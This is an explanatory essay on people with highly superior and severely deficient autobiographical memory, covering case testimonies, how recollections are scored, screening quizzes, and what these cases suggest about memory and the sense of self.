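# Highly superior and severely deficient autobiographical memory as evidence on memory and selfhood

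## Two unusual kinds of memory and the claim they test

Autobiographical memory is a person's memory of the events she lived through and the facts she knows about herself. It varies among healthy people, in a few cases enormously. An American woman whom researchers call AJ can name the day of the week for a date from her past and describe what she was doing then, according to *Scientific Reports on Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, from UC Irvine's Center for the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory. *Lifelong impairment in episodic re-experiencing* (Conti, Teghil and colleagues, 2023) describes DR, a 53-year-old Italian woman who cannot relive any event of her life. She knows that she took a holiday, for example, but cannot recall particular events from it, even when people close to her offer reminders.

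AJ has highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM), which means remembering far more of one's past than usual, and DR has severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM), which means remembering far less. Many psychologists hold that a person's sense of who she is depends on remembering her past, an idea philosophers usually trace to John Locke in the seventeenth century. Cases like AJ's and DR's offer a way to test this idea.

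### Two conditions, few cases

People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) can accurately recall and date personal events from most days of their lives without deliberate memory techniques. Parker, Cahill and McGaugh described one such person, AJ, in 2006 and proposed the name "hyperthymestic syndrome", from a Greek word for remembering. AJ, whose real name is Jill Price, finds the ability exhausting. *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues, 2012), the first group study, examined AJ and ten others and introduced the present name.

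Unlike other memory prodigies, people with highly superior autobiographical memory don't use a technique. Someone who recites thousands of digits of pi has usually practised a method, and the digits have nothing to do with his life. LePort and colleagues mention that S., the mnemonist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria made famous, described living his personal life "as in a haze".

SDAM is a lifelong inability to relive personal events, in a healthy person with otherwise normal cognition. Palombo, Alain and colleagues (2015) named it in *Severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) in healthy adults*, based on three middle-aged adults. The words "lifelong" and "healthy" distinguish SDAM from episodic amnesia, in which brain injury or disease destroys a patient's memory for personal events. DR holds a master's degree, manages her work and social life without help and has no history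 of neurological illness. Salim, Dickson and Collings (2026), in *Fragments of Self*, describe a 60-year-old military veteran who scored 95 out of 100 on a standard cognitive examination but knew his own past largely from what family and friends had told him.

Nobody has a firm count of either group. Estimates for HSAM include "over 50" people from UC Irvine's Center for the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory, around 120 worldwide in Axios' *People living on the two extremes of memory* (2019), and almost a hundred since AJ in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a systematic review by Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024). Published studies draw on far fewer people. Talbot and colleagues found twenty studies that met their criteria, eight of them about a single person, and three of the brain-imaging papers used the same eight people. The largest group numbered 33. More recent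 samples are no bigger, with twelve people in *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory* and three in *Modulation of midfrontal theta and posterior alpha during the construction and elaboration* by Pedale, Van der Lubbe and colleagues (2026).

The published record on SDAM is even thinner. When Conti and colleagues described DR in 2023, they could cite only three earlier cases, all from 2015. Peng and Levine (2025), in *Cortical thickness and volume differences in individuals with Severely-Deficient Autobiographical Memory*, have since compared the brains of a larger group with those of matched controls. Thousands of people have reported having SDAM in an online survey by Brian Levine, the Toronto neuroscientist whose laboratory named the condition, but the survey relies on self-description rather than testing.

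Palombo, Sheldon and Levine (2018), in *Individual Differences in Autobiographical Memory*, place the two conditions at opposite extremes of a single dimension of remembering. That may be right, but when The Psychologist covered the 2015 paper, it was still unclear whether people with SDAM are at the low end of the ordinary range or have a qualitatively different kind of memory. The answer affects how far findings about SDAM generalise. If SDAM is the low end of a continuum, the findings probably apply, more weakly, to people with merely poor recall. If it is a separate condition, people with SDAM may have developed their own ways of keeping track of themselves, and we could infer less from them about everyone else.

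### What a person can know about her past

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory from semantic memory in 1972. Episodic memory is memory for particular events, set in a time and place. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, such as that Lisbon is in Portugal, which a person can have without remembering when or how she learned them.

Psychologists call the facts a person knows about herself personal semantics. Renoult, Armson and colleagues, in *Classification of general and personal semantic details in the Autobiographical Interview*, divide them into autobiographical facts ("I have 2 children"), self-knowledge of traits, opinions and preferences ("I am persistent"), and repeated events, such as a weekly trip to the grocery store. The borders are not sharp. "It was the first time that I had gone to Paris" is a fact about a life, but it also refers to a particular place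 and moment in a way that "I was born in Paris" does not.

Re-experiencing is the sense of reliving a past event as one's own, with some of its sights, sounds and feelings. Psychologists call this awareness autonoetic, or self-knowing. Tulving came to treat it as a defining part of episodic memory and, as Renoult and colleagues recount, tied it to the self. In his view, a person who re-experiences an event represents herself as a single being who continues through time.

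SDAM removes re-experiencing but leaves most personal semantics in place. A person with SDAM can state where she grew up, what she does for a living and whether she is shy. The condition can therefore show what happens to the self when people know the facts of their past but cannot relive it, though not what happens to a self without any memory.

### Scoring a recollection

To compare people on this, researchers need to measure how much of what someone says about the past is episodic. They usually use the Autobiographical Interview, which Levine and colleagues published in 2002. The participant picks one event, specific in time and place, from each of five periods of life: childhood, adolescence, early adulthood, later adulthood and the past year. She first describes it without interruption. The interviewer then encourages her to say more, and finally asks set questions about what happened,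 when, where, what she perceived, and what she thought and felt.

A trained scorer divides the transcript into details, each roughly a clause long, and sorts them into internal and external. Internal details belong to the event and are specific to its time and place. External details are everything else, such as facts, repeated events, other occasions, repetitions and remarks about remembering. In the scoring manual in Renoult and colleagues' paper, "Madrid is hot" is semantic, and so external, while "Madrid was hot when I was there" is episodic.

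Suppose a woman whom the interviewer has asked for an event from early adulthood says this (the example is invented):

"My sister lives in Porto. We used to visit her every summer. One evening in August we walked down to the river, it started to rain, and she slipped on the steps. I laughed, and then I felt awful. I've never been good in a crisis. Porto gets a lot of rain. Anyway, she slipped. I don't know why I still think about it."

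| Kind of detail | What she said | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Internal: happenings | we walked down; it started to rain; she slipped; I laughed | 4 |
| Internal: time | one evening; in August | 2 |
| Internal: place | to the river; on the steps | 2 |
| Internal: feeling | I felt awful | 1 |
| External: autobiographical fact | my sister lives in Porto | 1 |
| External: repeated event | we used to visit her every summer | 1 |
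| External: self-knowledge | I've never been good in a crisis | 1 |
| External: general knowledge | Porto gets a lot of rain | 1 |
| External: repetition | she slipped | 1 |
| External: remark about remembering | I don't know why I still think about it | 1 |

That makes nine internal details and six external ones, fifteen in all. The internal-to-total ratio is 9 ÷ 15, or 0.60.

Now suppose she remembers only the facts. "My sister lives in Porto. We used to visit her every summer. She slipped on the steps once; she still tells that story. Porto gets a lot of rain. I've never been good in a crisis. I can't tell you any more than that." Two details are internal (the slip and the steps) and six are external, so the ratio falls to 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25.

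Researchers use the ratio because some people talk more than others, and a speaker who doubled both her internal and external details would keep the same score. But the ratio can also drop when external details rise and internal ones hold steady, and older adults reliably produce more external details than young adults. It therefore helps to see both counts as well as the ratio.

The second version above shows a deeper limitation. The woman got credit for two internal details that she may know only because her sister keeps telling the story. The scorer infers from a transcript that the speaker is, in the manual's words, "presumably re-experiencing" the event. That inference is usually reasonable, but it is weaker for people who have spent a lifetime learning their own past as a set of facts. They could get a middling score without reliving anything.

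### What "self" and "depends" can mean

The claim that the self depends on memory is ambiguous, because "self" can refer to at least four things. Numerical identity is being one and the same person over time, as the woman drawing a pension is the girl who once started school. Felt continuity is the sense of being the same person now as in the past and the future. A person's self-concept is her beliefs about what she is like, including her traits and roles. Her life story is her account of her life, in which she selects, orders and interprets events.

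An ordinary person can have some of these without the others. A man who found religion at forty may feel that he has nothing in common with the person he was at twenty, which means his felt continuity is low. He may still have a very clear self-concept, and his life story, with a conversion in the middle, is probably more coherent than most. No one doubts that he is numerically the same man.

"Depends" is ambiguous too. A person might need episodic memory to form a self, or need it to keep a self she already has, or episodic memory might be part of what a self is. Similarly, a house needs scaffolding only while it is being built and repairs to stay standing, while its walls are part of the house itself.

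An adult who loses her episodic memory in an accident has already had decades to form a self, so her case is evidence about whether keeping a self requires that memory. People with SDAM report never having been able to relive their past, so they are the better test of whether forming a self requires reliving it. No test score can settle whether memory is part of what a self is, though scores can make one answer seem more or less natural.

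### The claim as psychologists put it

The most influential version of the claim comes from the self-memory system, a model that the psychologist Martin Conway set out with Christopher Pleydell-Pearce in 2000. In this model, people construct each memory when they need it from a layered store of knowledge about their lives, rather than playing back a recording of the event. Broad periods, such as the years at a particular school, are at the top. Below them are extended and repeated events; *Autobiographical emotional induction in older people through popular songs* gives "the weekend I spent in London" and "Christmas dinners with my family" as examples. Specific episodes are at the bottom.

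A person's current goals and the beliefs about herself that go with them, which Conway called the working self, control how memories are constructed. Her goals affect which memories come to mind, and what she remembers limits which goals and beliefs she can plausibly hold. A parent who often remembers shouting, for example, will find it hard to go on thinking of herself as patient. Researchers on HSAM still start from this view. Pedale and colleagues open their paper by calling autobiographical memory fundamental to forming a self-identity and guiding future behaviour, and cite Conway and Pleydell-Pearce for it.

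The model makes no clear prediction about SDAM. DR told her examiners that she searches for an event by starting from a period of her life and working down, which is roughly the route Conway describes, but she reaches patchy, "abstracted" memories that she does not relive. Her sense of self should be intact if it depends mainly on the upper layers, which are largely personal semantics, but not if it needs specific episodes as evidence. Some psychologists lean towards the second view, holding that certain vivid, emotional events, most of them from adolescence and early adulthood, become "self-defining memories". *What effort is required in retrieving self-defining memories?* takes up this idea.

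In 2003, Susan Bluck listed three functions of autobiographical memory, which Conti and colleagues summarise. The self function is to develop the self and keep it continuous over time. The social function is to support empathy and dealings with other people. The directive function is to help solve problems and guide behaviour, partly by predicting what will happen. Bluck's account is easier to test than Conway's model because each function implies that people with unusual memories should do certain things unusually well or badly.

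### What would count for or against it

People with SDAM provide a test of whether reliving is necessary. If it is necessary for forming a self-concept, they should describe their own traits vaguely, change their answers from one month to the next, or disagree with friends who know them well. Self-descriptions as detailed, stable and accurate as anyone's would be strong evidence against that version of the claim. A weak sense of persisting through time would support Tulving's link between that sense and re-experiencing, while an ordinary one would count against it. If reliving is necessary for the directive function, they should plan badly or repeat mistakes that reliving a memory would have helped them avoid. If it is necessary for the social function, they should have trouble with empathy or in their relationships.

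Assessing the life story takes more care. A good one contains scenes, which are made of the internal details that people with SDAM lack by definition, so a low score for vividness would add nothing to the diagnosis. The informative result would be whether the person can order and interpret events, for example by explaining how one part of her life led to another.

Studies of HSAM can test whether more memory brings more of the supposed benefits: a firmer sense of continuity, a richer life story, and better forecasts of one's own feelings. They cannot show that memory is necessary for anything, because nobody with HSAM lacks it. If people with HSAM do no better than controls, these benefits do not grow steadily with memory. But a defender of Bluck or Conway could reply that ordinary memory is already enough to provide them. Results from HSAM are therefore a weaker test of the claim than results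 from SDAM.

Both groups differ from other people in more than memory. Many people with SDAM say that they cannot form mental images, as Axios noted, and one group with HSAM had scores for obsessional symptoms indistinguishable from those of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, according to Talbot and colleagues. A difference in felt continuity might therefore come from the imagery or the obsessionality rather than from memory. Samples of three or twelve people make it harder to separate these causes, and studies that small can easily miss a real difference.

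## What people with each kind of memory say about their lives

Jill Price, the first person researchers identified as having HSAM, came to them with a complaint about her memory. On 8 June 2000, when she was 34, she emailed James McGaugh, a memory researcher at the University of California, Irvine. VPM's *The Woman Who Can't Forget*, an excerpt from the 2008 memoir Price wrote with Bart Davis, quotes her telling him that her recall by date went back to 1974 and was "non-stop, uncontrollable, and totally exhausting". *Total Recall* (McRobbie, 2019), a profile the Guardian first ran in 2017, quotes another line from the correspondence, in which she wrote that most people had called her memory a gift, "but I call it a burden".

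When someone asks Price about a day, she can recall it, but memories also come unasked. A date on television, a name or a song on the radio sets one off, and it leads to others that are years apart. In the memoir she compares this to watching home movies of her whole life on shuffle. To McRobbie she described a split screen, with the present on the left and a reel of memories on the right. Her mother used to tell her not to dwell on things, and Price would answer that she wasn't dwelling and that the memories simply came. Eventually she gave up explaining. When she read a draft of the first scientific paper about her, she wept because someone had finally heard her.

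She writes, however, that she hates the idea of losing any of her memories, and she goes back to some for comfort. While drying her hair, she will run through every 4 October of the past forty-odd years as a game. She also went home annoyed from her first visit to McGaugh because she had thought she would get a pill, though it is unclear what she wanted it to do. Her complaint is mostly that she can't control when memories arrive, which is compatible with wanting to keep them all.

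In her memoir, Price writes that memory helps most people build a sense of self, but "in so many ways my memory is my sense of self". She feels as though she still had all her earlier selves inside her, "nested as in a Russian doll", with a complete replica of the Jill of each past day. Other people make stories of their lives by forgetting most of what happened and reworking the rest. Price says she has not been able to do this, and that she has not so much a story of her self as "a remarkably detailed memory of my self".

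The doll is an ambiguous image. A set of nested dolls is one object, which suggests strong felt continuity, but Price writes about the dolls almost as separate people, each of them the self she was on a particular day, "like her or not". She can recall more of her past selves than other people can, but she doesn't claim to feel more like a single person. Her remark about having no story is also hard to take quite literally, since it appears in a memoir. She found it strange to pare down her memories for the book, but she did so with a co-writer's help and came away with a clearer idea of what had shaped her. She can apparently produce a life story, but she may lack the ordinary forgetting that pares down much of other people's memories for them.

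### People who enjoy it, and one who manages it

Price is not typical. According to McRobbie, most participants in the 2012 group study told Aurora LePort that their memories were not a burden, and all of them enjoyed replaying the past. Bob Petrella, a stand-up comic who became a television writer and producer, had known since adolescence that his memory was different, but thought it no odder than having red hair. When he is stuck in traffic, he ranks the best June Saturdays of his life. For his fiftieth birthday he compiled the *Book of Bob*, which describes his most memorable day for each date in the calendar. One favourite is 15 April 1967, when he was sixteen and sat on the roof of the local newspaper listening to a battle of the bands in the street below.

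Petrella had to choose one year's 15 April for his book and leave out the others, a kind of selection that Price finds very hard. The book is an anthology, though, and a reader could finish it without learning how any part of his life led to the next.

Some people with HSAM also take pride in remembering accurately. Craig Stark, a neurobiologist at Irvine, co-wrote a study showing that people with HSAM form false memories much as other people do. He told McRobbie that some participants disliked the result because having accurate memories is central to their identities. This connection between memory and self differs from the one Price describes, because being someone who never forgets is a trait, like being good at chess, and so belongs to personal semantics.

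A 17-year-old French student known as TL describes a vivid but orderly memory. *Teenager with hyperthymesia exhibits extraordinary mental time travel abilities* (Dolan, 2025) summarises the case report by Valentina La Corte, Pascale Piolino and Laurent Cohen in the journal Neurocase. TL pictures her memories in a large white room with a low ceiling. She arranges them by theme, with areas for family, holidays, friends and her soft toys, and each toy has a tag showing who gave it to her and when. She keeps what she learns at school in a separate "black memory", which has no layout or feeling and takes deliberate effort to fill. She has other rooms for her moods, including one of pack ice where she cools down when angry and a "military room" that she associates with guilt and with her father's absences on service.

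TL can visit a memory at will, seeing it through her own eyes or from outside. Other children accused her of lying when she mentioned this, and she did not tell her family until she was 16. She scored well above the norm on a test of recalling events from childhood and adolescence, and at the top of the expected range on another test that also asks people to imagine future events. But the researchers did not check her recall of dates and public events, as studies of HSAM usually do, and TL said that some of her memories came from photographs, family stories and dreams. Her case is therefore better evidence that a person can control vivid recollections than that she has HSAM in the strict sense.

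### Anxiety, order and absorption

Price rents storage space for a neatly organised collection of dolls, Beanie Babies and songs taped off the radio. Petrella used to clean his groceries with antibacterial wipes. Rick Baron, another of the early cases, kept his banknotes sorted alphabetically by the issuing bank's city. Several research groups have used questionnaires to measure how common such habits are. LePort and colleagues measured obsessional symptoms in two groups, and Valerio Santangelo and colleagues did so in a third. *Individual differences and correlates of highly superior autobiographical memory* (Patihis, 2016) compared people with HSAM and controls of similar age and gender on a wide range of traits. The table gives the main results, mostly from the review by Talbot and colleagues.

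| Trait | Study | People with HSAM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessional symptoms (Leyton inventory, short form) | LePort and colleagues, 2012 | 11 | Higher than controls; nine reported traits such as hoarding or avoiding germs |
| Obsessional symptoms (Leyton inventory, long form) | LePort and colleagues, 2016 | 30 | Mean of 31.75, against 33.3 for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder |
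| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms (Personality Assessment Inventory) | Santangelo and colleagues | 8 | Mean at the 92nd percentile |
| Depression | LePort and colleagues, 2012 | 11 | Minimal range |
| Anxiety | Patihis | 20 | Higher for psychological anxiety; no difference for bodily anxiety |
| Absorption and fantasy proneness | Patihis | 20 | Higher than controls |
| Tolerance of ambiguity | Patihis | 20 | Lower than controls |
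| Empathy | Patihis | 20 | Normal |

People with HSAM had high obsessional scores. Their mean was only a fifth of a standard deviation below that of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose standard deviation was 7.7. But scores varied more among people with HSAM, with a standard deviation of about 11, and many of them must have scored well below the clinical average. A symptom score is also not a diagnosis. Two of the single cases, a 20-year-old student known as BB and a man known as GC whom researchers tested at 75 and again at 80, showed no signs of the disorder, so a person evidently doesn't need to be obsessional to have HSAM.

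LePort told McRobbie that obsessive people may strengthen their memories by rehearsing them obsessively, and that in her group the people who remembered better were also more obsessional. Santangelo and colleagues, however, found that people with higher obsessionality scores did not recall memories faster or in more detail. But their sample had only eight people, and in a sample that small a correlation has to be about 0.7 to reach the usual threshold for significance.

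Absorption is a tendency to become wholly immersed in an experience, such as a film or a piece of music, and fantasy proneness is a tendency to daydream often and vividly. Both were also associated with better memory among the people with HSAM in Patihis's sample. Perhaps people who are immersed in an event take in more of it, and people who daydream a lot replay it more often, though Patihis presents such pathways as speculative. The link with absorption could also come from the questionnaire, which includes an item about recollecting past experiences so clearly that it is like living them again. People with HSAM will presumably agree with that item even if they are not otherwise prone to absorption. Much of the study was exploratory, and with so many traits compared, a few differences could arise by chance.

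These findings make Price's testimony harder to interpret. She took medication for anxiety and had had periods of depression, and an anxious person who needs order may struggle to stop thinking about the past even with an ordinary memory. Other people studied individually had worse troubles. A man known as MM had major depression, and a woman known as RS had diagnoses that included autism, post-traumatic stress disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Talbot and colleagues add that none of the HSAM participants with a reported occupation had steady employment. But those reports cover only a few people, one of them a student, while press coverage has featured the actress Marilu Henner, Petrella and a radio announcer.

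No comparable set of personality or well-being scores seems to exist for SDAM. *Living life in the third person* (2015), a press release on Medical Xpress about the first three cases, describes highly educated people who functioned normally at work and socially and had no psychological disorder that could explain their memory. Salim and colleagues found no mood symptoms in the military veteran whose case they reported in 2026. Neither observation shows whether people with SDAM are more or less satisfied or anxious than other people, so for now the evidence is their own accounts.

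### Knowing a life without reliving it

Susie McKinnon, a retirement specialist for the state of Washington, was the first person researchers identified as having SDAM. According to WIRED's *The Strange Case of the Woman Who Can't Remember Her Past* (2016), she cannot recall any moment of her marriage or any of the cruises whose souvenirs decorate her house. She knew that she had sung a solo on stage three months earlier, but when she played the reporter a recording, she giggled with surprise at the tremble in her voice. In BBC's *Could you have this memory disorder?* (2018), she says of a family wedding that somebody else might as well have attended it, and that it "doesn't feel like something I did."

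For years McKinnon didn't know that her memory was unusual. She says in Global News' *Living with SDAM means living without memories* that as a child she made up stories about her past from family photographs and relatives' anecdotes, and assumed everyone else did the same. In 1977 a friend training as a physician's assistant tried out a memory quiz on her. McKinnon objected to the questions about her childhood, saying that no one remembers that sort of thing.

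In *(A)phantasia and SDAM*, the slides of a conference talk, the physicist Nicholas Watkins (2016) says he discovered that his memory was unusual through an article in the Independent on Sunday of 7 December 1997. Its writer described memories flooding back in the manner of Proust, and Watkins realised that he had no such recall and no pictures in his head. He spent about twenty years looking for an explanation, starting with Victorian surveys of mental imagery, and travelled to Toronto in 2011 to see Levine's team. He concluded that his SDAM was "real, but limited in its scope", and was pleased to have contributed to science. In *(A)phantasia and severely deficient autobiographical memory*, a paper in the journal Cortex, Watkins (2018) presents his own story alongside evidence that some scientists have worked with little or no imagery.

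Sadie Dingfelder, a science writer, is more enthusiastic. Her web page *Severely Deficient Autobiographical Memory (SDAM)* describes SDAM as one end of the normal range rather than a disorder. She can tell plenty of stories from her life but can't relive them, and she soon forgets the weather, the clothes and the date. She counts this as a strength. After a film she forgets the characters' names and parts of the plot but remembers the themes, and she says that what she remembers of her life "hangs together nicely".

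Dingfelder says her life story is coherent even though she has forgotten most of her days, whereas Price remembers her days but says she has no story. Nobody has tested whether Dingfelder's account of her life is more coherent than other people's. A person who remembers fewer events may have fewer that don't fit the story.

The military veteran was more worried. Recent conflicts with other people had made him fear he was developing dementia, so he went to a memory clinic. A scan showed what was probably an air-gun pellet beneath his right eye socket, and he could not remember how it got there. Salim and colleagues ruled out dementia, diagnosed SDAM and discussed support, including psychological help. He declined it. He wanted to understand his condition but did not want to change the way he lived.

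His refusal is stronger evidence of contentment than a remark to a journalist would be, because he was turning down an actual offer. However, no treatment is known to restore reliving. The blogger behind Aether Mug expresses a similar view outside a clinical setting in *I Do Not Remember My Life and It's Fine*. He regards his memory for past episodes as weaker than most people's but has never felt at a disadvantage.

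It is less clear how far people who cannot relive their past still feel that it is their own. Levine said the first three cases seemed to have experienced their past "in the third person", and McKinnon's remarks fit that description. But Brons (2019), in *Aphantasia, SDAM, and Episodic Memory*, argues that people with SDAM have personal and affective memories, and that these are separate faculties from re-experiencing. If Brons is right, a person could be unable to relive her wedding and still remember it as hers, with some feeling attached. McKinnon seems to lack that sense of ownership and feeling too, but she may be a more extreme case than others.

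### Arguments, losses and records

McKinnon told Global News that she can't stay angry with someone because she doesn't remember, and she jokes that forgetting arguments may be why she and her husband, Eric Green, have stayed together. She might forget that someone wronged her, or she might remember it but no longer feel the anger. The quarrels with Green sound like the first case, but a 1986 attack on him is clearly an example of the second. A group of white men attacked Green, who is black, while he was out fishing. He came home with welts on his head, and the couple cried together. WIRED reports that McKinnon knows all this, but the fear has not stayed with her, and she can only imagine what it was like.

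WIRED describes her as unfamiliar with regret or longing for the past. Global News found her sometimes wistful when friends talked about their experiences, because she knows she has had marvellous ones and will never relive them in that way. These reports are compatible, because she doesn't miss particular days but wishes she could.

Price has the opposite problem. Her husband, Jim, died on 30 March 2005, aged 42, two years after their wedding. McRobbie writes that the memory of the wedding weighs on Price as heavily as the memory of his open, empty eyes after a stroke. Since his death she has felt "paralysed", afraid of wasting another decade. She often thinks about how her life would have gone if she had chosen differently. She says everyone has such turning points, but other people don't remember every one. It is hard to know how much of this is due to HSAM, because a woman with an ordinary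 memory who loses her husband at 39 may also feel stuck ten years later. WIRED reports no comparable bereavement in McKinnon's life.

People with poor memories can also have conflicts in their relationships, as the veteran did. Salim and colleagues don't describe what the conflicts were about, so his memory may have had nothing to do with them. But a man who depends on family and friends for the facts of his past is at a disadvantage in any dispute with them about who said what.

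Price keeps more records of her past than McKinnon, who can't relive hers, though one might expect the opposite. Price has written at least one diary entry a day since the early 1980s, on calendars, index cards and even her bedroom wallpaper. She says that writing a memory down makes it real and helps to organise her thoughts, and that she doesn't re-read the diaries. She wants someone to bury them with her or blow them up in the desert. WIRED suggests that the notes help her remember, but if she doesn't re-read them, any benefit would have to come from writing them. HSAM does not require a diary, since Talbot and colleagues report that only three of the eleven people in the 2012 study kept one.

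McKinnon once started a journal to see whether it would preserve her memories, but dropped it within three days because she felt that trying to capture every moment would stop her from experiencing it. She doesn't take photographs, and the few albums in the house are in an upstairs office. She has memorised a set of anecdotes from the album of her 1981 wedding, and she tells them well. While showing the album to WIRED's reporter, she learned from Green that a close friend had been at the ceremony. The friend had taken the pictures, so she wasn't in any of them. The reporter points out that anyone might forget the photographer, but McKinnon hadn't known her friend was there because the album didn't show her.

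### Who they say they are

No interviewer seems to have asked any of these people directly who they are, but McKinnon and Price both introduced themselves to a scientist by email. Price gave her age and described her memory. McKinnon wrote to Levine in August 2006 that she was 52 and "extremely stable", with a very satisfying life and a well-developed sense of humour. Her traits and her satisfaction with life are both personal semantics.

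WIRED's reporter was sure that McKinnon knows very well who she is. She is bashful, curious and funny, with firm opinions and a circle of friends. She married Green although her conservative father disapproved, and at some point she left the Catholic Church. But she lacks a feeling for her earlier selves, and has no impression of ever having been small. When she sees her 1972 yearbook photograph, she knows that the "dorky little innocent thing" is her, but the reporter writes that once she puts it away, she has in her own mind always been the woman of sixty she is now. She is unaware of having been anyone different, more than she feels cut off from the girl in the picture, so it would be wrong to call her sense of continuity broken. Price, by contrast, remembers thousands of her former selves.

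Dingfelder writes of "we SDAMers" and calls people with typical memories neurotypical. Her unusual memory has become part of her self-concept, much as accuracy has for some people with HSAM. Watkins also connects his condition to his work, treating it as a puzzle about how differently scientists think.

These accounts are good evidence that a person can have a detailed and confident self-concept without reliving her past. They don't show that the self-concept is accurate, since someone with mistaken beliefs about herself could sound just as sure.

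### How far to trust these accounts

The people who volunteer for research have usually recognised themselves in something they read or saw. McRobbie reports that McGaugh received more than 600 emails after the American television programme 60 Minutes featured five "memory wizards" in December 2010. By 2011, researchers had confirmed only 22 people with HSAM. Many of the later participants therefore came forward after seeing cheerful people show off a gift, whereas Price had written because she had a problem. This alone might explain why fewer of them call their memory a burden. The screening also affects who is studied, because it relies on dates. McGaugh admits that it misses people who remember their lives superbly but don't bother to date their memories.

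Dingfelder writes that all the recorded cases of SDAM are "perfectly healthy and happy", but this partly reflects how SDAM is defined. Researchers look for it in healthy people, and The Psychologist noted that the first three cases had no known recent psychological trauma or disturbance. A miserable person with the same memory might well receive another diagnosis. Dingfelder also tells readers that if they think they have SDAM, they probably do. Levine was more cautious. Hundreds of people had contacted his team by 2016, and he told WIRED that testing might confirm SDAM in only a dozen or so.

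Some of the testimony comes to us through other writers. Price's memoir has a co-writer, and its account of her first exchange with McGaugh differs from McRobbie's. In the memoir, Price calls her memory exhausting in her first email, and McGaugh replies within 90 minutes that he would be interested in meeting her if she lived nearby. In McRobbie's account, he first offers to direct her to somewhere she can get help, and she makes the complaint in her reply. The discrepancy is trivial, but the book's statements about selfhood were written and edited in the same way.

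Journalists also shape these accounts. WIRED's reporter suspects McKinnon is lucky, and McRobbie thinks Price's life has made her tired. In Slow Boring's *I don't see images in my mind and I feel fine*, a writer with aphantasia complained that a New Yorker essay made people like him seem emotionally crippled. He thinks they are more even-tempered than everyone else.

Another difficulty is that these people have read the science. Price says she reached her view of memory and selfhood while writing the book, after learning about research on memory. McKinnon said Tulving "gave me the words". She and Watkins both recognised themselves in his prediction that there would be healthy, intelligent people who "know but do not remember". Watkins refers to the results of the 2015 paper as "our" results, so he was apparently one of its three participants. At least two of the three founding cases, then,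 had learned to describe their memories in Tulving's terms before anyone tested them. Their descriptions may still be accurate, but the fact that they match his theory is not independent support for it.

No one can directly compare their own memory with another person's. McKinnon thought that other people were inventing their pasts, and Petrella thought his recall was a minor quirk. Price writes that remembering a day is like reliving it. But Talbot and colleagues report that in the study by Santangelo and colleagues, people with HSAM rated their reliving no higher than controls did. Ordinary memories may be just as vivid while they last, or the ratings may mean little because people can only judge a memory against the most vivid one they have had.

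People's claims about how their condition began are even weaker. Price dates hers to July 1974, when her family's move to Los Angeles made her determined to remember the home she had lost. In the email she said it began when she was eleven, but she was eight in 1974. Petrella traces his memory to a game he played at seven that was no fun the next day. McGaugh suspects that such stories are partly attempts to explain a memory ability the person already had.

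It is particularly hard for people with SDAM to establish that they have always been like this, because that is a claim about their past. Someone who can't remember an air-gun pellet hitting his face can't reliably say whether he ever had a head injury, or whether he could once relive his childhood. McKinnon has better evidence, because her friend's quiz shows that she already had trouble in 1977, in her early twenties.

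## Tests of near-total recall

Most people who tell researchers that they remember nearly every day of their lives turn out to be wrong. Laboratories therefore screen volunteers, usually with two telephone quizzes that LePort and colleagues used for their 2012 group study.

The Public Events Quiz has thirty questions about events from the volunteer's lifetime. In half of them, she hears about an event, such as Jimmy Carter winning the Nobel Peace Prize, and has to date it. In the other half, she hears a date and has to say what happened. Each time, she also names the day of the week. She needs half of the 88 points to advance.

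In the 10 Dates Quiz, which other laboratories call the Random Dates Quiz, a computer picks ten dates between the volunteer's fifteenth year and the day of the test. For each, she names the weekday and describes both a public event from within a month of the date and something she did herself. Each answer earns a point, and the pass mark is 65%.

LePort and colleagues screened 115 adults who believed they had HSAM. About 40 passed the first quiz, and many of the others did no better than controls. Of the 36 who took the second quiz, 31 passed. Eleven people came to the laboratory, and the table compares their answers on the random dates with those of 13 controls.

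| Answer | Eleven people with HSAM | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 97% | 14.6% |
| Public event near the date | 87% | 1.5% |
| Personal event | 71% | 8.5% |
| Whole quiz | 85% | 8.2% |

Guessing a weekday gives a one-in-seven chance of being right, or about 14%, so the controls were evidently guessing. The people with HSAM did worst on the personal events, where they had no answer for almost three dates in ten.

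The personal event is also the answer that researchers check least, and volunteers earn the point for describing one whether or not anybody can confirm it. Weekdays and public events make up 20 of the 30 points, so someone with an excellent memory for calendars and news could in principle pass without recalling anything from their own life. Laboratories do not always apply the pass mark strictly. Pedale, Van der Lubbe and colleagues report in *Modulation of midfrontal theta and posterior alpha* that their three participants with HSAM averaged 71.1% on the random dates, with a standard error of 20.6 points. Unless the standard error is a misprint, at least one participant must have scored below 65%.

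### Checking answers against records

Parker, Cahill and McGaugh could check what AJ told them about a date against what she had written in her diary at the time. They also asked her for the dates of 24 Easters, which can fall anywhere from late March to late April. She got 23 right, and two years later she got all 24.

Anyone can look up the date of Easter, so the Easter result is better evidence of AJ's command of the calendar than of her memory for her own life. Her consistency about personal events matters more. Talbot and colleagues report that when researchers gave her the same dates a second time, her answers matched her first answers perfectly.

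LePort and colleagues had less evidence for checking the memories of most of their eleven participants. They asked participants about five events likely to have left some record, including the first day of primary school, the eighteenth birthday and the last final exam at college. They then asked for class photographs, college transcripts, diaries and calendars, and looked up the weather and locations themselves. Ten participants made no errors in the details the researchers could check, and the eleventh made one error in 33.

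On average, however, the researchers could check only about 34 of the 145 details each person gave. The others included thoughts, feelings and conversations, which rarely leave a record. The controls gave only about 25 details in all, and the researchers generously treated everything they said as true.

### Other kinds of memory

The eleven also took standard laboratory tests, but three did not complete them all. The table gives the average scores on the memory tests.

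| Test | HSAM | Controls | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of 14 unfamiliar faces | 9.67 | 4.81 | Yes |
| Questions about a picture of 15 objects | 6.00 | 3.61 | Yes |
| Retelling a short story | 17.43 | 13.53 | Yes |
| Yes-or-no questions about the story | 14.50 | 13.41 | No |
| Repeating digits | 11.91 | 10.84 | No |
| Repeating digits backwards | 10.22 | 7.05 | No |
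| Redrawing an abstract design | 21.13 | 20.68 | No |
| Remembering word pairs | 3.44 | 3.00 | No |

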